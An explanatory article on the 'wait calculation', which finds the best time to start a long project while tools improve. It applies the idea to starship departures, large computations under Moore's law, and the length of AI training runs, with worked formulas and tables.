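# The Wait Calculation: When Starting Later with Better Tools Beats Starting Now

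## The choice between starting now and waiting for better tools

The wait calculation is a method for choosing when to begin a long project while its tools are still improving. It finds the starting date that minimizes the total of waiting time and working time. Andrew Kennedy worked it out in 2006 for interstellar travel, where a journey could last centuries and a ship that leaves later may well arrive earlier. The same problem comes up in other long jobs whose tools are getting faster, such as large computations and research that AI systems may soon do much faster than people.

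Fiction writers had the idea long before anyone did the mathematics. In A. E. van Vogt's short story "Far Centaurus", published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in January 1944, four college friends set out for Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, a voyage of about 500 years. A drug keeps them in suspended animation, and they wake at long intervals to look after the ship. Shortly before arrival, one of them picks up hundreds of radio stations. People who left later in faster ships settled the system long ago, and the trip from Earth now takes three hours. Buhlert (2020), in *Retro Review*, recounts that the settlers have named planets after the four men and receive the three survivors as honored guests. The survivors are still miserable, because they cannot work the simplest machines and smell so bad to their hosts that they have to keep away from the public.

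Before van Vogt, Don Wilcox's "The Voyage That Lasted 600 Years" (1940) also ended with a slow ship reaching a world that faster ships had already colonized, but "Far Centaurus" is the story people cite. Paul Gilster, who runs a website on interstellar flight, uses it in Centauri Dreams' *Remembering 'Far Centaurus'* (2004) to pose what he calls the starship paradox, the question of why anyone would send a slow ship if a faster one will surely pass it. He also reports an estimate by Robert Forward, a physicist who wrote about starships, as a colleague remembered it. If a ship left today on a thousand-year voyage, a ship launched a century later could fly the same mission in a hundred years. The second crew would arrive 200 years from now, 800 years before the first.

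In Bernhard Kellermann's novel *Der Tunnel*, the best-selling book in Germany in 1913, an engineer named Mac Allan spends about 26 years building a railway tunnel under the Atlantic. Its trains sell out for their first three months. Airships take 36 hours to make the crossing and fast motorboats take two and a half days, and only the rich can afford either, while the tunnel can carry 40,000 people a day at popular prices. The usual retelling, which Centauri Dreams' *A Radium Age Take on the ‘Wait Equation’* (2022) follows, changes the story into an example of the wait calculation on Earth. In that version, the train crosses in 24 hours, but nobody wants to take it because people can by then fly between New York and Berlin in less than a day.

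In the novel, the machinery has gone out of date. Allan admits in a newspaper article that the drills he was once proud of are old-fashioned and that other engineers have bored through the Rocky Mountains faster than he could have. Unlike the retelling, which is about a result that nobody needs, Kellermann's novel is about one that everybody wants, but achieving it cost far more than it would have later and killed some nine thousand people.

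### Exponential improvement and doubling time

Whether waiting is better than starting now depends on how fast the tools improve. Improvement is exponential when speed grows by the same factor over equal periods. The doubling time, *h*, is how long the speed of the available tool takes to double. If today's tool has speed *v*₀, the tool available after *t* years has speed *v*₀ × 2^(*t*/*h*). Growth of about 7 percent a year means a doubling time of roughly ten years. Forward's estimate of a tenfold gain in a century gives a doubling time of about 30 years, and Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, got 15 years from two centuries of speed records.

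Suppose a job would take 40 years with today's tools, the speed of available tools doubles every ten years, and whoever starts the job has to keep the tools they started with.

| Start (years from now) | Working time (years) | Finish (years from now) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 15 | 14.1 | 29.1 |
| 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 30 | 5 | 35 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 42.5 |

Waiting ten years saves twenty years of work, so the project finishes ten years sooner. Waiting another ten saves only ten more years of work, which leaves the finish date unchanged. Any further decade of waiting delays the finish, because each doubling in tool speed takes another ten years to arrive but saves half as much work as the one before. In this example, the best time to start is just before year 15, and a team that starts then finishes about eleven years ahead of one that starts today.

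If the job instead needs ten years with today's tools and everything else stays the same, a team that starts now finishes in year 10, while a team that waits a decade finishes in year 15. Even waiting one year delays the finish, because it saves only about eight months of work. Fast improvement therefore doesn't justify waiting unless the job is long enough compared with the doubling time.

The same arithmetic limits what Kennedy called the incentive trap, in which people put off a departure because they expect a later, faster one to overtake it. Later ships will be faster, but under steady exponential growth none will overtake a ship that leaves on the best date, because their extra speed won't make up for their later start. People can keep putting off departure indefinitely if they compare only the ships' speeds and leave out the time spent waiting.

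### Finishing early and working less

The best date in the table is best for someone who wants the result as soon as possible, but someone else may want to use as little labor as possible. These aims are easy to confuse because people can make the same complaint, that the project should have waited, whether the result came late or took too much labor.

Suppose the ten-year job takes a team of five. If they start now, they finish in year 10, the earliest possible date, after 50 person-years of work. If they wait ten years, they finish in year 15 after 25 person-years. So the team should start now if it cares about the finish date and wait if it cares about the labor.

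Minimizing labor doesn't determine how long the team should wait, because waiting longer always reduces the work further. Waiting twenty years reduces it to 12.5 person-years, and waiting thirty reduces it to about six. Someone has to set a deadline or decide how much delay matters. Suppose the team minds a year of its own work exactly as much as a year's delay in the result, and adds the two together. Starting now then scores 20 (ten years of work, and a result in year 10). Waiting ten years also scores 20 (five years of work, and a result in year 15). The lowest score, about 19, comes from waiting a little under five years. Giving delay a different weight would change the best starting date.

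Starting now can also take more labor than waiting, even if it doesn't delay the finish. In the 40-year example, a team that starts today and a team that waits until almost year 37 both finish in year 40, but the first works for forty years and the second for about three.

In space travel, it is not obvious whose labor counts. Once a ship is coasting, people at home have little work to do, but a crew that stays awake spends years of their lives on the trip. Sandy Montgomery, a NASA solar sail specialist quoted by Centauri Dreams, compared such a crew to the boys who signed on to clipper ships and grew up during the voyage. A crew like that might prefer a shorter trip even if it arrived later. Sponsors may also prefer shorter trips. According to Centauri Dreams, Jeff Greason has said that it would be easier to produce a 20-year mission to the nearest star than to find a way to fund a 200-year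 one.

Gilster thinks the question of when to launch matters less for missions from which no one at home expects data within a lifetime. His examples are ships whose passengers never intend to return and craft that carry microorganisms to spread life over thousands of years. He seems right that a later arrival would matter little, but waiting could still make these missions much cheaper.

### Three meanings of "overtaken"

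When people say that a later effort has overtaken an earlier one, they may simply mean that the earlier result arrives second. This happens to van Vogt's travelers, who reach the right star as planned but find other people already there. Their loss depends on what they wanted: nearly everything if it was to be the first people at Alpha Centauri, but much less if it was to get away from Earth.

People may also mean that nobody ever uses the early result, as happens to the tunnel in the popular retelling. This has little to do with which project finishes first, since a project can deliver first and still go unused if everyone prefers something else by then. A slower result can also stay in use. Passengers used the Channel Tunnel between Britain and France after it opened in 1994, even though there were already frequent flights and cheap ferries. Kellermann's engineer makes much the same case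 for his own tunnel when he talks about fares and capacity.

In other cases the early result helps to build the tool that overtakes it. "Far Centaurus" contains an odd example. During one of his waking spells, the narrator sees a giant spaceship on fire. After arriving, he learns that his own ship accidentally caused the explosion and, in Buhlert's account, that the disaster did a lot to advance spaceship technology, so the slow ship helped to improve the faster ones. A more ordinary example would be a laboratory that spends years on slow measurements, which other researchers then use to design and test a quicker method. It makes little sense to say the laboratory should have waited for the quicker method, since without its measurements the method would have come later or not at all.

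One project can fit more than one of these descriptions. Van Vogt's crew, for example, arrived second and also contributed by accident to the ships that beat them. The wait calculation gives only the date of a result, so judging early work also requires knowing whether anybody used the result and whether the later tool depended on it.

### What the calculation assumes

In its simplest form the calculation rests on four assumptions.

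1. Tools improve at a known rate.
2. They improve at that rate whether or not the project goes ahead.
3. A project cannot change its tools midway.
4. Delay costs only time.

A wrong guess about the rate of improvement can add years to a project. In the 40-year example, a team that expects speed to double every ten years waits until year 15. If speed doubles only every twenty years, the team finishes in about year 39, only about a year sooner than if it had started at once. If improvement stops on the day the waiting begins, the team finishes in year 55. Past growth is only weak evidence that improvement will continue. Heller's calculation extends the historical trend, but Heller only works out what follows if the trend continues and does not claim that it will.

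The second assumption is harmless for a small project that uses tools other people are improving anyway, but doubtful for a project that is a main customer or testing ground for the tool. The records on Heller's curve, from an 1804 steam locomotive onward, exist because people built those machines instead of waiting for better ones.

The third assumption fits starships best, since a ship between the stars can hardly stop for a new engine. Even then it may not hold, as in Robert Heinlein's novel *Time for the Stars*, where a faster-than-light ship catches up with a slow one and takes the crew home. On the ground, projects commonly change tools midway. Allan expects to replace his outdated machines one after another while the trains run, and he will still have the tunnel he has already dug. A project that can do this risks much less by starting early than the table suggests.

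The last assumption is that a year of waiting does no harm beyond the lost time, so the calculation only adds waiting time to working time. Real delays usually do other harm. Specialists retire, sponsors move on to other projects, and the object of a study may decay before anyone examines it. A team twenty years into a forty-year job may also have partial results that people can already use, whereas a team that is still waiting has none.

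## How the best departure date for a starship is calculated

If all four assumptions hold, a few lines of calculus give the best departure date. Let *N* be the number of years the journey would take at today's speed, and *t* the number of years the crew waits before leaving. The speed of available ships doubles every *h* years, so after a wait of *t* years the journey takes *N* × 2^(−*t*/*h*) years. Counted in years from today, the arrival date is

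*T* = *t* + *N* × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

*T* is smallest where its slope is zero:

1 − *N* × (ln 2/*h*) × 2^(−*t*/*h*) = 0

Here ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. Solving for *t* gives the best wait:

*t* = (*h*/ln 2) × ln(*N* × ln 2/*h*)

Putting this wait back into *N* × 2^(−*t*/*h*) gives the length of the journey, and *N* cancels out. The journey lasts *h*/ln 2 years, about 1.44 doubling times, however far away the star is, though a crew going to a more distant star has to wait longer before leaving. When a journey would take *J* years with the ships available at the time, waiting one more year shortens it by about *J* × ln 2/*h* years. Waiting is worthwhile until that saving falls to one year, which happens when *J* equals *h*/ln 2.

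The waiting threshold is *h*/ln 2. If the journey takes less than this at today's speed, the formula gives a negative wait, so the crew should leave now. In the earlier example with a ten-year doubling time, the threshold is 14.4 years, so the 40-year job should wait and the ten-year job should start now.

Heller works through a case in which today's ships would need 100 years and speed doubles every 15 years. The threshold is 15/0.693, or 21.6 years. Dividing 100 by 21.6 gives 4.62, whose natural logarithm is 1.53, and multiplying 1.53 by 21.6 gives 33.1. The ship should therefore leave in 33.1 years. It would arrive just under 55 years from now, 45 years before a ship that leaves today. Any later ship that leaves within the next 99 years would also arrive before today's ship.

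A crew that repeats the calculation later gets the same departure date. After 15 years, for example, the journey would take 50 years instead of 100, and the formula gives a wait of 18.1 years, which is what remains of the original 33.1.

### Kennedy's journey to Barnard's Star

Kennedy (2006) used this result in *Interstellar Travel* to show a way out of the incentive trap. Fear of being overtaken justifies waiting only until the best departure date.

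Kennedy's example is a journey to Barnard's Star, six light years away. Centauri Dreams starts from a speed of 150 kilometers per second, at which the journey takes 12,000 years. That is roughly ten times the speed at which the New Horizons probe would cross Pluto's orbit. Kennedy first supposes that speed doubles every century and that the crew wants a journey of 100 years. The crew must then wait 690 years and arrives 790 years from now. It would arrive a little sooner if it left earlier and accepted a longer trip. Kennedy, quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), puts the best departure about 635 years from now, with a journey of 145 years. The formula gives almost the same answer for *N* = 12,000 and *h* = 100, a wait of 638 years and a journey of 144.

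Kennedy says that this result assumes growth of about 1.4 percent a year, which probably describes the economy or its energy supply rather than ship speed. A ship's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so if energy grows by 1.4 percent a year, speed can grow by only about 0.7 percent, doubling every century. If speed itself grew by 1.4 percent a year, it would double every 50 years, and the best plan would instead be to leave after 368 years and arrive after 440.

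Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017), an account of Heller's paper, gives Kennedy's minimum as 712 years from 2006, also at 1.4 percent growth. This differs from Kennedy's wait of 635 years and total of 780, and from the 440 years that result from applying 1.4 percent growth directly to speed. It may be based on a different starting speed, or it may be a mistake. Kennedy's own two figures fit the formula and are safer to use.

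Appell (2020), in *Q*, did the same calculation for Proxima Centauri, 4.2 light years away, starting from the Juno space probe's speed of 24 kilometers per second. At that speed the journey would take 53,000 years. With a doubling time of 100 years, the best wait is 852 years and the journey takes 144 years. Appell's crew leaves two centuries later than Kennedy's and goes to a nearer star, but both crews spend the same time traveling. Appell also calculates that a ship leaving for Proxima today would have an 852-year head start, but the later ship would overtake it only 2.3 years after launching.

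But Appell's doubling time is wrong. Appell fits a curve to two speeds, 27 meters per second for a horse in 1800 and 24,000 for Juno in 2010, which imply a doubling about every 21 years. With that figure, the best wait for Proxima falls from 852 years to about 230, and the journey takes 31 years.

Kennedy considers the best departure date most important in a race. In *The Wait Calculation*, Kennedy (2013) advises would-be colonists to treat their departure date as a significant risk, because a crew that leaves on the best date arrives before a crew that leaves on any other. In a comment on Centauri Dreams, Kennedy added that groups competing for the same planet will have invested heavily and will need a return. In the Barnard's Star example, a crew that waits until the journey takes 100 years leaves about 50 years after the best date but arrives only eight or nine years after the crew that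 left on that date. That delay determines who settles the planet first, but it would hardly matter to a scientist who wants data from the star.

Kennedy also suggests that a civilization able to launch several ships could stagger their arrivals, so that each crew expects either to be welcomed by people already there or to be joined by others soon afterwards. A crew that leaves on the best date should find an empty planet. Kennedy concludes that if a crew leaves on another date and still finds the planet empty, growth must have slowed or stopped. That goes too far, because the planet may also be empty because nobody else set out.

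### Heller's speed records and the limit of light speed

Heller assumes much faster growth than Kennedy. He calculates the rate from two speed records, the 1 meter per second of the Penydarren steam locomotive in 1804 and the 17 kilometers per second at which Voyager 1 was leaving the solar system in 2015. Over those 211 years, speed grew by an average of 4.72 percent a year, doubling about every 15 years, which gives a waiting threshold of about 22 years. At this rate, the best plan for Kennedy's 12,000-year journey to Barnard's Star would have been to leave after 137 years and arrive after a total of 158.

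Speed cannot keep doubling near the speed of light, so Heller also calculates a version in which the energy available to the ship keeps growing instead. At low speeds, going twice as fast takes four times the energy, so the energy quadruples every 15 years. Close to light speed, the same increase in energy adds less speed. In the 100-year example, this correction shortens the best wait only slightly, from 33.1 years to 32.8, and the ship arrives after 55.1 years instead of 54.8.

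The correction also gives Heller's best-known result, that the best time to leave for Alpha Centauri is when ships can travel at 19.6 percent of the speed of light, regardless of how slow they were when the waiting began. At the waiting threshold, the trip takes about 22 years, and covering 4.3 light years in that time requires just under a fifth of light speed. Breakthrough Starshot, a project to push tiny sail-driven probes to the stars with lasers, aims for 20 percent. If it succeeds, waiting for a faster probe to Alpha Centauri will not bring an earlier arrival.

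For more distant stars, waiting still leads to an earlier arrival after ships reach 20 percent of light speed. Heller calculated how long to wait for ten nearby systems, assuming the technology keeps improving at the historical rate. The last column below shows each distance divided by the speed at departure.

| Star | Distance (light years) | Further wait (years) | Speed at departure (% of light speed) | Journey (years) |
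|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Centauri | 4.3 | 0 | 20 | 22 |
| Sirius | 8.6 | 13 | 36 | 24 |
| Epsilon Eridani | 10.5 | 17 | 42 | 25 |
| Tau Ceti | 11.9 | 20 | 46 | 26 |
| 70 Ophiuchi | 16.6 | 25 | 57 | 29 |

The journeys no longer all take the same time. Near light speed, each year of waiting adds less speed than the simple formula assumes, so waiting stops being worthwhile when the journey would still take more than 22 years. Even so, a probe could reach any of the ten systems within about 55 years of Starshot's start. If Starshot began within 45 years of Heller's paper, probes could visit all ten within a century of the paper's publication.

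All these times are for people on Earth. Koberlein points out in *waiting game* that a journey at a large fraction of light speed takes less time for those on board, and may be worth making even if another ship arrives first. On the trip to 70 Ophiuchi, 29 years on Earth would be about 24 for the crew.

### What a mistake costs

A starship that misses the best departure date by a few years arrives only slightly later than it could have. In Heller's 100-year example, leaving ten years too early delays arrival by 2.7 years, and leaving ten years too late delays it by 2.0 years. The delay rises quickly after that, since for small errors it grows with the square of the error. It is almost 13 years for a ship that leaves twenty years early and seven years for one that leaves twenty years late.

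A wrong guess about the growth rate changes the departure date less than one might expect. The table below uses the same 100-year journey and varies only the doubling time. The last column is for a crew that believes the doubling time is 15 years and leaves in year 33, whatever the actual doubling time is.

| Actual doubling time (years) | Best wait (years) | Earliest arrival (year) | Arrival after leaving in year 33 |
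|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 24.1 | 34.9 | 37.8 |
| 15 | 33.1 | 54.8 | 54.8 |
| 30 | 36.2 | 79.5 | 79.6 |
| 60 | 12.5 | 99.1 | 101.3 |

The arrival date varies by decades across the growth rates considered, but leaving in year 33 never delays it by more than three years compared with leaving on the best date. The best wait is short when growth is fast, because the journey soon becomes short enough to start, and when growth is very slow, because waiting gains little. The best wait is longest at a rate in between, but no steady growth rate justifies waiting more than *N* divided by *e* (about 2.718), where *N* is the journey time for a ship leaving now. For a 100-year journey, that limit is 37 years.

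Stagnation causes a longer delay. If progress stops on the day the crew begins to wait, and the crew still leaves in year 33, the journey takes the full 100 years and the ship arrives in year 133, 33 years later than if it had left at once. With continued growth, waiting would have brought the arrival forward by 45 years. If these were the only two possible outcomes, the chance of an immediate stop would have to be above 58 percent for leaving today to give the earlier arrival on average. Even if growth lasts only nine years and then stops for good, a crew that waits until year 33 still arrives slightly ahead of one that left at once.

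A crew that monitors progress can also stop waiting if progress stalls. If it leaves after ten years without improvement, it arrives in year 110. But it is hard to tell whether those ten years are a pause or the end of progress.

### Will ships keep getting faster?

Kennedy's case for steady growth, summarized in Centauri Dreams' *Growing Our Way to Centauri* (2006), comes from economic history. Recessions in earlier centuries lasted eight to ten years on average, while those since the Great Depression have lasted months. The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's people, and the population took until about 1600 to recover. Yet about 150 years after the plague, Europeans had reached America, were trading with China and India, and had spread credit banking and double-entry bookkeeping. Gilster, a medievalist by training, finds this optimism hard to accept.

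The examples show that economies recover, but not that vehicles get faster whenever economies grow, and recent decades suggest otherwise. The Technium, a blog about technology, reproduces a chart by George Whitesides, then head of the spaceflight company Virgin Galactic, in which top speed rises steadily for two centuries and then levels off. Readers of Centauri Dreams found the same problem in Heller's curve. It lists Voyager 1 under 2015, though the probe was launched in 1977, and one reader complained that nothing had supported the exponential trend for forty years. Solar probes have gone much faster, but they gain speed by falling toward the Sun, which does not help a ship that has to leave the solar system.

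Moving Voyager's point back to 1977 gives a doubling time of about 12 years up to that date and no growth in escape speed afterwards. Suppose a crew in 1977 had a ship that could reach its star in 100 years, but waited 33 years because it expected speeds to keep growing. The crew would have left in 2010 with a ship no faster than before, and would arrive in 2110 instead of 2077.

The start of Heller's curve is also open to question, because horses and sailing ships could both travel faster than the Penydarren locomotive in 1804. Heller calculates that doubling or halving the speed at either end would change the doubling time by only about a year, but a galloping horse is more than twenty times as fast as that locomotive. Starting from the horse, as Appell does, makes the doubling time 21 years and raises the waiting threshold to 31 years. Leaving for Alpha Centauri would then be worthwhile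 at about 14 percent of light speed. Heller's figure of 19.6 percent is less exact than it looks, because it depends heavily on which vehicle begins the series. Heller warns that such growth rates are hard to determine and that small changes in them have dramatic effects.

*Energy, Incessant Obsolescence, and the First Interstellar Missions* (Millis, 2011) looks at energy instead of speed records. World energy production grew by an average of 1.89 percent a year between 1980 and 2007, with a standard deviation of 1.73 percentage points. Millis projects dates from the average and from one standard deviation on either side. If speed rises with the square root of available energy, these three growth rates give the following results for Kennedy's 12,000-year journey.

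| Energy growth per year | Doubling time for speed (years) | Best wait (years) | Arrival (years from now) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.62% | 39 | 302 | 358 |
| 1.89% | 74 | 504 | 611 |
| 0.16% | 867 | 2,828 | 4,079 |

This range probably overstates the uncertainty from the energy data, because the standard deviation measures how much single years differed, and an average over 27 years varies much less. But nobody can tell from those 27 years whether the next five centuries will resemble them.

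Millis's own projections cover a colony ship for 500 people with no particular destination, meant to preserve humanity if Earth becomes uninhabitable, and a ten-tonne probe that stops at Alpha Centauri and returns data within 75 years of launch. Even with perfectly efficient propulsion, the earliest launch dates are about 2200 for the colony ship and about 2500 for the probe. Heller's dates are much earlier mainly because Starshot's probe is so light. At 19.6 percent of light speed, the ten-gram probe in Heller's calculation carries about as much energy as one and a half Space Shuttle launches, using Millis's figure for the Shuttle. The ten-tonne probe needs nearly 200,000 times as much, although it travels at less than a third of that speed.

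Millis also discusses "incessant obsolescence", the belief that newer ships will pass any ship already on its way, and finds that it becomes irrelevant under several conditions. It matters little for the colony ship, which has no destination that a newer ship could reach first.

### Holding out for a breakthrough

A crew that has reached the best date may still hope for a discovery that makes ships suddenly much faster. Kennedy thinks it should leave anyway. Overall growth is the sum of growth in many connected sectors, so one discovery is unlikely to change the total much. Kennedy also told readers of Centauri Dreams that innovations are a product of the growth rate, not separate from it.

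That argument suits a whole economy better than vehicle speed, where a single new technology can set the record. In 1894, the Benz Velocipede, the first production car, could reach 19 kilometers per hour. In 1906, a Stanley steam car reached about 205, more than ten times as fast. At Heller's average rate, speed would have less than doubled in those twelve years. Starshot would be a far bigger jump. By Heller's estimate, it would be about a thousand times faster than the trend in 2040, and the trend does not reach 20 percent of light speed until 2191.

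Heller's average already includes past jumps, though. The change from steam engines to cars, aircraft and rockets is a large part of why speed grew by 4.72 percent a year. A crew that uses this rate to find its departure date, and then waits longer because it expects another jump, counts the same progress twice. Only a jump larger than usual would justify the extra delay.

The length of the journey also limits how much time a later breakthrough could save. In Heller's example, a ship that leaves on the best date travels for 21.6 years. Even a discovery that made travel instantaneous would have to come within those 21.6 years to bring the arrival forward. In Kennedy's example, where growth is slower, the journey takes 144 years, so there is much more time for a breakthrough that would let a later ship arrive first.

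A small extension of the formula shows how much the chance of a breakthrough can delay departure. Suppose each year brings a 1 percent chance, on top of normal growth, of a discovery that makes ships ten times faster. When the journey would take *J* years, a year of waiting then saves an additional 0.009 × *J* years on average, because the discovery would cut the travel time by nine-tenths. To arrive as early as possible on average, the crew should leave when the journey has shrunk to 1/(ln 2/*h* + 0.009) years. Unless the discovery comes sooner, that means waiting four years past the original date in Heller's example and 120 years in Kennedy's.

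Kennedy's advice is therefore nearly right when ordinary progress is fast, because the crew has little left to gain from a breakthrough. In the slow-growth case that Kennedy uses, it holds only if breakthroughs are very rare. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a breakthrough each year would justify waiting up to 18 years longer to leave for Barnard's Star.

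## The same calculation for computers and AI training runs

Estimates of how fast ships improve come from a handful of speed records. Computers have a much better-known rate of improvement, Moore's law. Gordon Moore wrote in 1965 about the number of components on a chip, but people often use a looser version, in which the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 18 months. At that rate, the waiting threshold is 18/ln 2, or about 26 months.

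*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) presented this result more than six years before Kennedy's paper. It is partly a joke, written in two days according to a footnote, but the mathematics is sound. In its model, a researcher with a fixed budget buys one computer and keeps it until the calculation is finished. The Arizona researchers call the time spent waiting to buy "slack". If the job would take 41.2 months on today's machine, the researcher should wait a year. The newer machine then needs 26 months, so the result arrives 3.25 months sooner than it would have by starting at once.

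They also calculate the longest someone can wait without finishing later than if they had started immediately. For a 40-month job, that is about 25 months, followed by 15 months of computing. By their formula, waiting ten months before the same job saves just under three months, not the five they state, and that is about the most any wait can save. Jobs a little over the threshold gain little from waiting, but a ten-year calculation would finish in five and a half years, including an initial wait of three years and four months.

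Frenkel (2012), in *Simulations*, uses the same calculation, with the same 26-month threshold, to advise scientists who simulate molecules. If a group starts a five-year calculation today and never upgrades its computer, a rival that waits 1.8 years for a faster machine will finish a year earlier. Frenkel admits that it is somewhat unrealistic to assume the group never upgrades. He concludes that it isn't useful to buy a computer for a calculation that will take several years. He accepts that trying to solve an important problem first can be a good reason to run a massive simulation, but he sees little scientific value in setting a record for the largest or longest one.

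Frenkel also warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. His own figures don't give a single rate. He says computers became about 10¹⁵ times faster in 60 years, which means a doubling every 14 months and a threshold of 21 months instead of 26. In some cases better algorithms brought even larger gains. Frenkel writes that a scientist in the 1960s could have used Moore's law to predict the size of today's simulations, but not the methods that now make it possible to study rare events.

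### A training run with a fixed release date

Training a large AI model is also a long computation whose tools keep improving. Thousands of chips process a huge body of data and repeatedly adjust the model's parameters. Meanwhile, chips get cheaper for the same performance, and researchers find methods that need less computation. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, examines how long such a run should last.

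Gottbrath and colleagues fix the amount of work and look for the earliest finish. Sevilla and colleagues instead fix the release date, *T*, and look for the starting date, *S*, that gives the most computation by then. Suppose the lab buys its chips when it starts, and the computation a dollar buys grows at a continuous yearly rate *g*. The total is then proportional to

*e*^(*gS*) × (*T* − *S*)

Starting slightly later gives the run better chips but less time to use them. The two effects cancel when *T* − *S* = 1/*g*, so the best run lasts 1/*g* years. A longer run does less computation by the release date than one that starts later on better chips.

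This is the waiting threshold again. Anything that grows at a continuous rate *g* doubles in *h* = ln 2/*g* years, so 1/*g* equals *h*/ln 2. The two problems have the same answer because the plan that finishes a job earliest also gets the most work done by its finishing date. If another plan did more work by then, it would have finished the original job sooner.

In the model, *g* is the sum of the growth rates of everything a later start would improve. Chip performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. For algorithms, Epoch used an earlier estimate from image recognition, where the computation needed for a given result fell 44-fold in seven years. Labs' budgets were growing faster than either, and a lab that waits for a bigger budget can buy more chips.

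| What improves while the lab waits | Combined yearly rate (*g*) | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.281 | 3.55 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 0.822 | 1.22 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

The original post gave 2.5 months for the last row, an error that Epoch corrected in 2023.

The 1999 advice depends heavily on its doubling time. If computers had improved only as fast as these chips, the threshold would have been almost 43 months, so the researcher with the 41.2-month job should have started at once. Waiting a year would have delayed the result by about two months.

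Growing budgets matter only if the lab has to buy all its chips at the start. If it can add chips during the run, it can start with the money it has and spend the rest as it comes in. The limit for hardware and budgets then goes back to 3.55 years. In May 2026, Epoch added a calculation that also includes algorithms. If the lab can't change its training method once the run has begun, that limit is 10.2 months.

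As with starships, a small mistake in the length of a run makes little difference. Under the simple formula, a run half as long as the best one does 82 percent as much effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms) by the release date, and a run twice as long does 74 percent.

### How fast are training methods improving?

Epoch AI later updated the estimate, with algorithms improving threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold. The natural logarithms of these factors add up to 1.40, so the longest worthwhile run is 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch left out budgets because it thinks labs can now add new chips during a run, with some engineering work.

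The algorithmic rate is the most uncertain part. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale, using their results on 38 benchmarks. They then used families of Llama models, which Meta had trained by the same method at different sizes, to estimate how much capability extra computation adds. They attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to algorithms. Their central estimate is a sixfold gain a year, twice Epoch's figure, which would shorten the longest worthwhile run to 5.7 months. But the three Llama families gave very different results, and the full range is from no gain to a 50-fold gain a year.

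Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found slower progress in a direct experiment, in which they trained small models using different combinations of public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given result 12-fold over those six years, and better models cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. But these runs were tiny by commercial standards, and Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps large models less. They say model research contributed mainly by making larger runs possible.

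The table combines each algorithmic estimate with hardware that improves 1.35-fold a year.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Estimate | Longest worthwhile run (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ho and colleagues, low end | 40 |
| 1.9-fold | Patel and Han | 12.9 |
| 3-fold | Epoch AI | 8.6 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central | 5.7 |
| 50-fold | Ho and colleagues, high end | 2.8 |

Other estimates fall mostly in the middle of this range. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a gain of 3.22-fold a year, with an interval of 1.54 to 6.75, but this comes from the falling price of running models, and the cost of training them may fall at a different rate. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) points out that AI, unlike the chip industry, has no single accepted pace of improvement. A limit of six months to a year seems reasonable, but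 the evidence doesn't support a figure as exact as 8.6 months.

The rate may also have changed recently. OpenAI published a measure of how badly 13 of its models predict a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that this measure had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. That doesn't make *g* seven times larger, because the measure also improves when a company trains with more computation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up its training for two years, and that it then benefited from two years of research at once. If so, the recent pace is a poor guide to next year's. The formula needs the rate over the coming months, which a lab can't infer from either period.

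### The test against real training runs

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a LessWrong post from a 2023 mentorship program that paired Epoch researchers with Harvard students, compared the model with actual training runs. Of the 746 runs in the initial dataset, only 95 were usable, mostly because the other records didn't give a length. The longest run, in 2019, lasted six months. The post tested four limits, using a newer estimate of algorithmic progress than the 2022 table. The limit was 42.6 months with hardware progress alone, 10 months with algorithmic progress added, 9.1 months with budget growth added instead, and 5.4 months with both. The six-month run exceeded only the 5.4-month limit.

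That is weak evidence against even the 5.4-month limit. By the model's formula, a six-month run does 99.4 percent as much effective computation by the release date as a 5.4-month run, so a lab would hardly notice the difference. It is also weak evidence for the longer limits, since labs could have had many other reasons to keep their runs under nine months.

The post's stronger evidence is about whether labs time their training runs to get better chips. If they did, they should be using recent ones. On average they used a chip that was two and a half years old, which roughly halved the computation they got per dollar. Runs of more than 10²⁰ arithmetic operations used chips that were three years old on average. Longer runs should also tend to have worse chips than shorter runs from the same year, because they had to start earlier. The post found this pattern only in 2016, for which it had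 just four runs.

Longer runs also got much more computation per dollar. The post takes this as evidence that labs could have done better by training for longer. The model predicts the same pattern for any run much shorter than its limit, so the result is evidence against the idea that labs choose the best length, but not against the limit.

Part of the explanation is that chips don't improve smoothly. New designs come out every year or two, so delaying a three-month run by a few weeks usually brings no better hardware. Members of EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, told the post's author that these jumps are too hard to predict to plan around. The author was more than 95 percent confident that the model doesn't describe how labs had chosen the length of their runs, but still found its limits plausible.

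Epoch accepted much of this in its reply. Developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late. Epoch still defended the argument as an upper bound, and expected a limit of about a year to roughly hold while hardware and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace.

### Why companies stop sooner

A company that buys chips for one run can use them again for the next, or to serve customers. The model assigns their whole price to one run, which makes long runs look better value than they are. Sevilla and colleagues say their model doesn't apply to labs that rent a small share of the available chips. A lab that could rent any number of chips for any length of time should wait until just before the release date, then train very quickly on a huge number of the newest ones. In practice, only so many chips can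 usefully work on one run at once, so no lab can shorten training to a few days simply by renting more.

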